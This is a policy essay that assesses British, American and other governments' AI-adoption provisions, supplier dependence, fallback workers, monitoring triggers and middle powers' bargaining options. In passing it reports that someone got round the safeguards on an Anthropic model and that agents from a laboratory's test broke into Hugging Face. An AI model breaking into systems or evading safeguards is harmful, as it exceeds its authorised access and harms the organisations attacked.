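A target for fast adoption puts careful adopters at a disadvantage. Suppose two councils rent the same agent for housing repairs. One spends six months limiting its permissions, registering it and training a reviewer. The other connects it to every system in a week. On any measure of speed, the second council is almost six months ahead, and a minister who cares about the ranking has a reason to praise that council.

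Dependence then grows without anyone choosing it. If 15% of the staff who know the old procedure leave each year and nobody trains replacements, 61% remain after three years and 44% after five. By then the second council could not easily go back to the old procedure, even if its reviewers found that they couldn't follow what the agent was doing.

Customers can also lose access to a supplier's models overnight. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two strongest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company therefore had to switch the models off for every customer. The order followed a report that someone had found a way round the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic thought the finding minor and disagreed with the order,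 but complied. Access returned about two and a half weeks later (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

The damage was limited because most customers could fall back on Anthropic's weaker models, which stayed available. Switching models is harder with an agent than with a chatbot. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may need controls on internal tools and autonomous agents that automatically send requests to a restricted model. A company without a list of its agents wouldn't know which ones had stopped working or which were breaking the law.

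Counting only AI uses that have a responsible person and a tested fallback would not fix Britain's target. The other six countries would not apply the same condition, so Britain would look slower for having been careful. The target therefore works against its aim of spreading AI that people have confidence in. Canada's target, a share of businesses by a fixed date, is easier to repair because it isn't measured against other countries. The British government's BridgeAI programme would be worth having without any ranking, because it pays for guidance and expertise that reduce the risks of adopting AI.

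### Automation without a way back

The White House tells the Defense Department to make each successful automation permanent, which assumes that the success will last. It might last for a conventional program that always gives the same output for the same input. But an agent's behaviour can change when a supplier updates the model, and the documents and websites it works with change too.

The department could also lose a supplier by its own choice. Earlier in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. If the department had moved its logistics paperwork permanently to Anthropic's models, it would have had to choose between banning the company and keeping that paperwork automated. The plan prepares for losing computing power by recommending agreements for priority access in a national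 emergency, but those agreements would not give the department access to a particular model.

Keeping a few people in practice would cost little by comparison. If a workflow employed 20 people at a total cost of $2 million a year, keeping two of them to handle a sample of cases by hand would cost $200,000 a year, or $2 million over a decade. If the department expected one serious stoppage in that time, the reserve would be worth its cost if it reduced the losses from that stoppage by more than $2 million. As written, the provision directs officials to remove such a reserve sooner. Deleting the word "permanently" and adding a reserve would repair it.

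### Monitoring that changes nothing

The American and British bodies that study AI's effect on jobs do useful research in any case, but its value to workers depends on whether the findings could change government policy.

An invented example shows how much the value of monitoring depends on acting on the findings. Suppose £1 billion of paid apprenticeships would bring £3 billion of benefits if AI is shutting young people out of work, and nothing otherwise. Ministers think there is a one in four chance that it is. Spending the money without finding out would lose £0.25 billion on average (0.25 × 3 − 1), so they do nothing. Accurate monitoring, with a commitment to act on it, would be worth £0.5 billion, a one in four chance of gaining £2 billion. It would be worth only £0.125 billion if ministers argued about the findings for so long that half the benefit was lost, and nothing if they never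 acted.

Governments already know how to write such a commitment. In American unemployment insurance, extra weeks of benefits become available automatically in a state when its insured unemployment rate reaches 5% and is at least 120% of its level in the previous two years.

Youth hiring would be a better trigger for AI than unemployment. Unemployment is only 4.6% in Anthropic's middle scenario for 2030, so a trigger like the American one would probably never fire. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young workers had reached 15% by July 2025, so a trigger set at that level would have started the apprenticeships that summer.

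It might also have started them for the wrong reason, since high interest rates could explain part of the gap. That mistake would be tolerable for apprenticeships, which also help young people in an ordinary slump, but serious for a tax on AI companies. A government could therefore use an early trigger for measures that would do little harm if mistaken and require stronger evidence for riskier ones. With that change, the monitoring provisions survive.

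### If agents spread slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan may be right that institutions will set the pace. In that case, agents would stay mostly in work with checkable results, such as programming, people in other work would go on using AI as an assistant for years, and six of the fourteen verdicts would change.

| Provision | If agents spread | If agents spread slowly | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
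| Regulatory sandboxes | Holds if amended | Holds as written | Most products do the same job after the trial as during it |
| Inventory of AI uses | Holds if amended | Holds as written | A stated purpose describes most systems well |
| Language models for federal staff | Holds if amended | Holds as written | Staff read the output before using it |
| AI courses for ten million workers | Fails | Holds as written | Drafting with a chatbot remains a useful skill |
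| Becoming the fastest adopter in the G7 | Works against its aim | Holds as written | Most of what firms adopt is easy to supervise |
| Permanent automation of military workflows | Works against its aim | Holds if amended | Computers can check the work, but the department still needs a fallback |

The British provisions gain most from the change. Much of the government's plan is reasonable for a country where people use chatbots a little more each year. Critics who call the plan obsolete are assuming that agents will spread quickly.

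The other eight verdicts stay the same, including four that call for amendments. Researchers will use agents on restricted data in either case, because programming and data analysis are what agents do best. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a laboratory's own test, so slow adoption elsewhere would not have protected it. General retraining had disappointing results before agents existed. A trigger for apprenticeships would take effect later or never, and would cost almost nothing until it did.

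Provisions that would work whether agents spread slowly or quickly deserve priority, because nobody yet knows which will happen and Canada's target runs to 2034. Funding for model testing and control research is useful either way. A council that has removed its checks cannot easily restore them if agents spread faster than ministers expected. Amendments that take little work also belong in this group. Two hours spent listing a system's permissions is a small waste if agents spread slowly, but the list may be the only record of what the system can do if they spread quickly.

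This reasoning has a limit, because a government that funded only what works in every future would build power stations and laboratories but do little for the purchasing clerk whose work an agent takes over. The British courses fail in one case, but the whole scheme costs at most £27 million, so they are still worth keeping as long as ministers don't count them as a response to automation. The order of priority matters most for large or irreversible commitments.

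### Countries that import their agents

For most countries, the companies that make the strongest agents are abroad. When Anthropic first released its Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026, the group included no firms or governments from outside the United States, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. By June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations. When the export order eased, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos.

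*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, sets out four options for middle powers. The last column of the table goes beyond the paper and covers how each option would fare if foreign agents did much of a country's office work.

| Option | Example | Main cost | If foreign agents do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the AI supply chain | The Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | A large investment in a guess about what AI will need | The income lasts as long as the agents' makers need the part |
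| Align with the United States or China | The United Arab Emirates, which traded capital and energy for American AI | Little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change | A political dispute can stop the work itself |
| Share projects with other countries | The EU's joint supercomputers | Slow agreement among members | A group can bargain over price and access |
| Hedge among several suppliers | Japan, which combines American cloud services with Japanese-language models | Skilled staff to run several systems | Switching gets harder as agents collect connections |

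Hedging between suppliers seems to offer protection against another order like June's, but it takes more work with agents than with chatbots. A chatbot user can switch by copying her question into another window. An office with fifty agents, each connected to five systems, would have to set up and test 250 connections again, which at half a day each would take 125 working days. Chatham House recommends that governments require suppliers' systems to work together and agree alternatives in advance. For agents, the alternative should also be handling some real cases before anyone needs it.

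An open model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is a cheaper fallback, and no foreign government can switch off a copy that a country already holds. Chatham House argues that relying on foreign open models is much better than relying on closed ones, though it still creates some dependence. The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, calls open source the most powerful lever that middle powers have. It regards national frontier models as a distraction, because a country's own model would probably fall behind the leaders within months.

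### Holding a bottleneck

Leicht advises middle powers to look for a sector that better AI needs in order to have effects in the real world. An AI system can design a vaccine, but someone has to test it and run the factory that makes it. He suggests that Germany and Japan automate their factories further, open up their industrial data, buy AI cheaply and use the resulting strength to bargain for access to models.

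His argument about bargaining power can be written as a formula. If AI multiplies the value of a country's industrial capacity *K* by *M*, and an ally adds capacity *k*, their joint output is

*M* × (*K* + *k*)

Without the ally, the country would need a multiplier of *M* × (1 + *k*/*K*) to produce as much. If the ally's industry is a fifth the size of the country's, the country would need AI that is 20% more effective, however good its AI already is. Leicht thinks that in a close race with China, the United States would prefer to trade for that capacity.

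One objection is that American agents will learn to design and run factories too, which would increase *K* and make the ally less useful. Leicht replies that countries have long found niches through comparative advantage, in which each gains by making what it is relatively best at, and that a country absorbed in an AI race can't also overtake its allies in manufacturing. This reply holds for the next few years, because factories take years to build. Over a longer period, comparative advantage guarantees that a country will have something to sell, but not at a price that supports current wages.

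Britain is badly placed to follow this advice, because services make up about four fifths of its economy and Leicht warns against relying on knowledge services that AI could replace or that could move abroad. Britain's best candidates are probably data and land. The government's Sovereign AI Unit has put £8 million into a dataset for drug discovery, and five AI Growth Zones offer data centres easier planning and access to power.

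Leicht suggested using such sites to bargain for access to AI models in an interview with Reed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, recorded a week after the June order. A country could let an AI company build a data centre quickly, with a gigawatt of capacity ready in one to two years, and ask in return for the same models that American businesses get. The company would then have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. Negotiating with the American government instead could invite unrelated demands, as happened with Britain's earlier technology deal, when American officials later brought food standards into the talks.

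Equal access would not have helped in June, when Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody, including American customers. A country that must have agents whatever Washington decides would need its own frontier model, which Leicht estimates would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is several hundred times the British fund, but less than half a per cent of those countries' combined output each year. The project would also need about three million advanced American chips, and American coding agents to do much of the early programming. Leicht doubts that it will happen.

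### Winning at deployment

The most optimistic proposal is to let others build the models and to use them better. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary for a British defence institute, argues that models close to the frontier are good enough for the great majority of uses, and proposes that Britain and Canada buy, test and certify AI together. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), which Leicht wrote with Dean Ball, likewise describes adapting imported AI as the race still open to middle powers. Leicht and Ball also warn, as the RUSI commentary does not, that income may move from workers to owners and, at the same time, to the countries that build the AI.

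How much tax revenue a country loses when an agent replaces a worker depends on what the agent costs. For example, a British clerk on £30,000 costs her employer £33,750 a year, of which about £8,630 goes to income tax and national insurance at current rates.

| Annual price of the agent | Extra profit for the firm | Corporation tax at 25% | Tax the Treasury loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £28,750 | £7,188 | £1,443 |
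| £30,000 | £3,750 | £938 | £7,693 |

The example leaves out any benefits the clerk claims and assumes that the firm keeps the saving as taxable profit. Even so, it shows why a country's gain from deployment depends on competition between suppliers. If the firm can easily change agents, the price stays low and most of the gain stays in Britain. Otherwise, the supplier can raise the price until the firm barely benefits, and the profit goes abroad. A country could therefore lead in deployment and still gain little from it.

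Governments have more influence over that price as customers than as investors. The European Union plans to put up to €10 billion of public money into as many as seven very large AI computing centres, while its public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a share of their public purchasing to one another's suppliers, in areas like hospitals, electricity grids and railways where control matters more than cost. This would be harder for general office software, where American platforms are already established. Brookings advises against competing on price in factory automation, where China is strong and accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

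Washington might object. In August, Reuters reported a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure AI supply chains. The draft tells members that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send it. The White House's 2025 plan warns that allies who can't get American AI will turn to rivals of the United States, and those allies could use that warning to argue that they should be allowed a second supplier.
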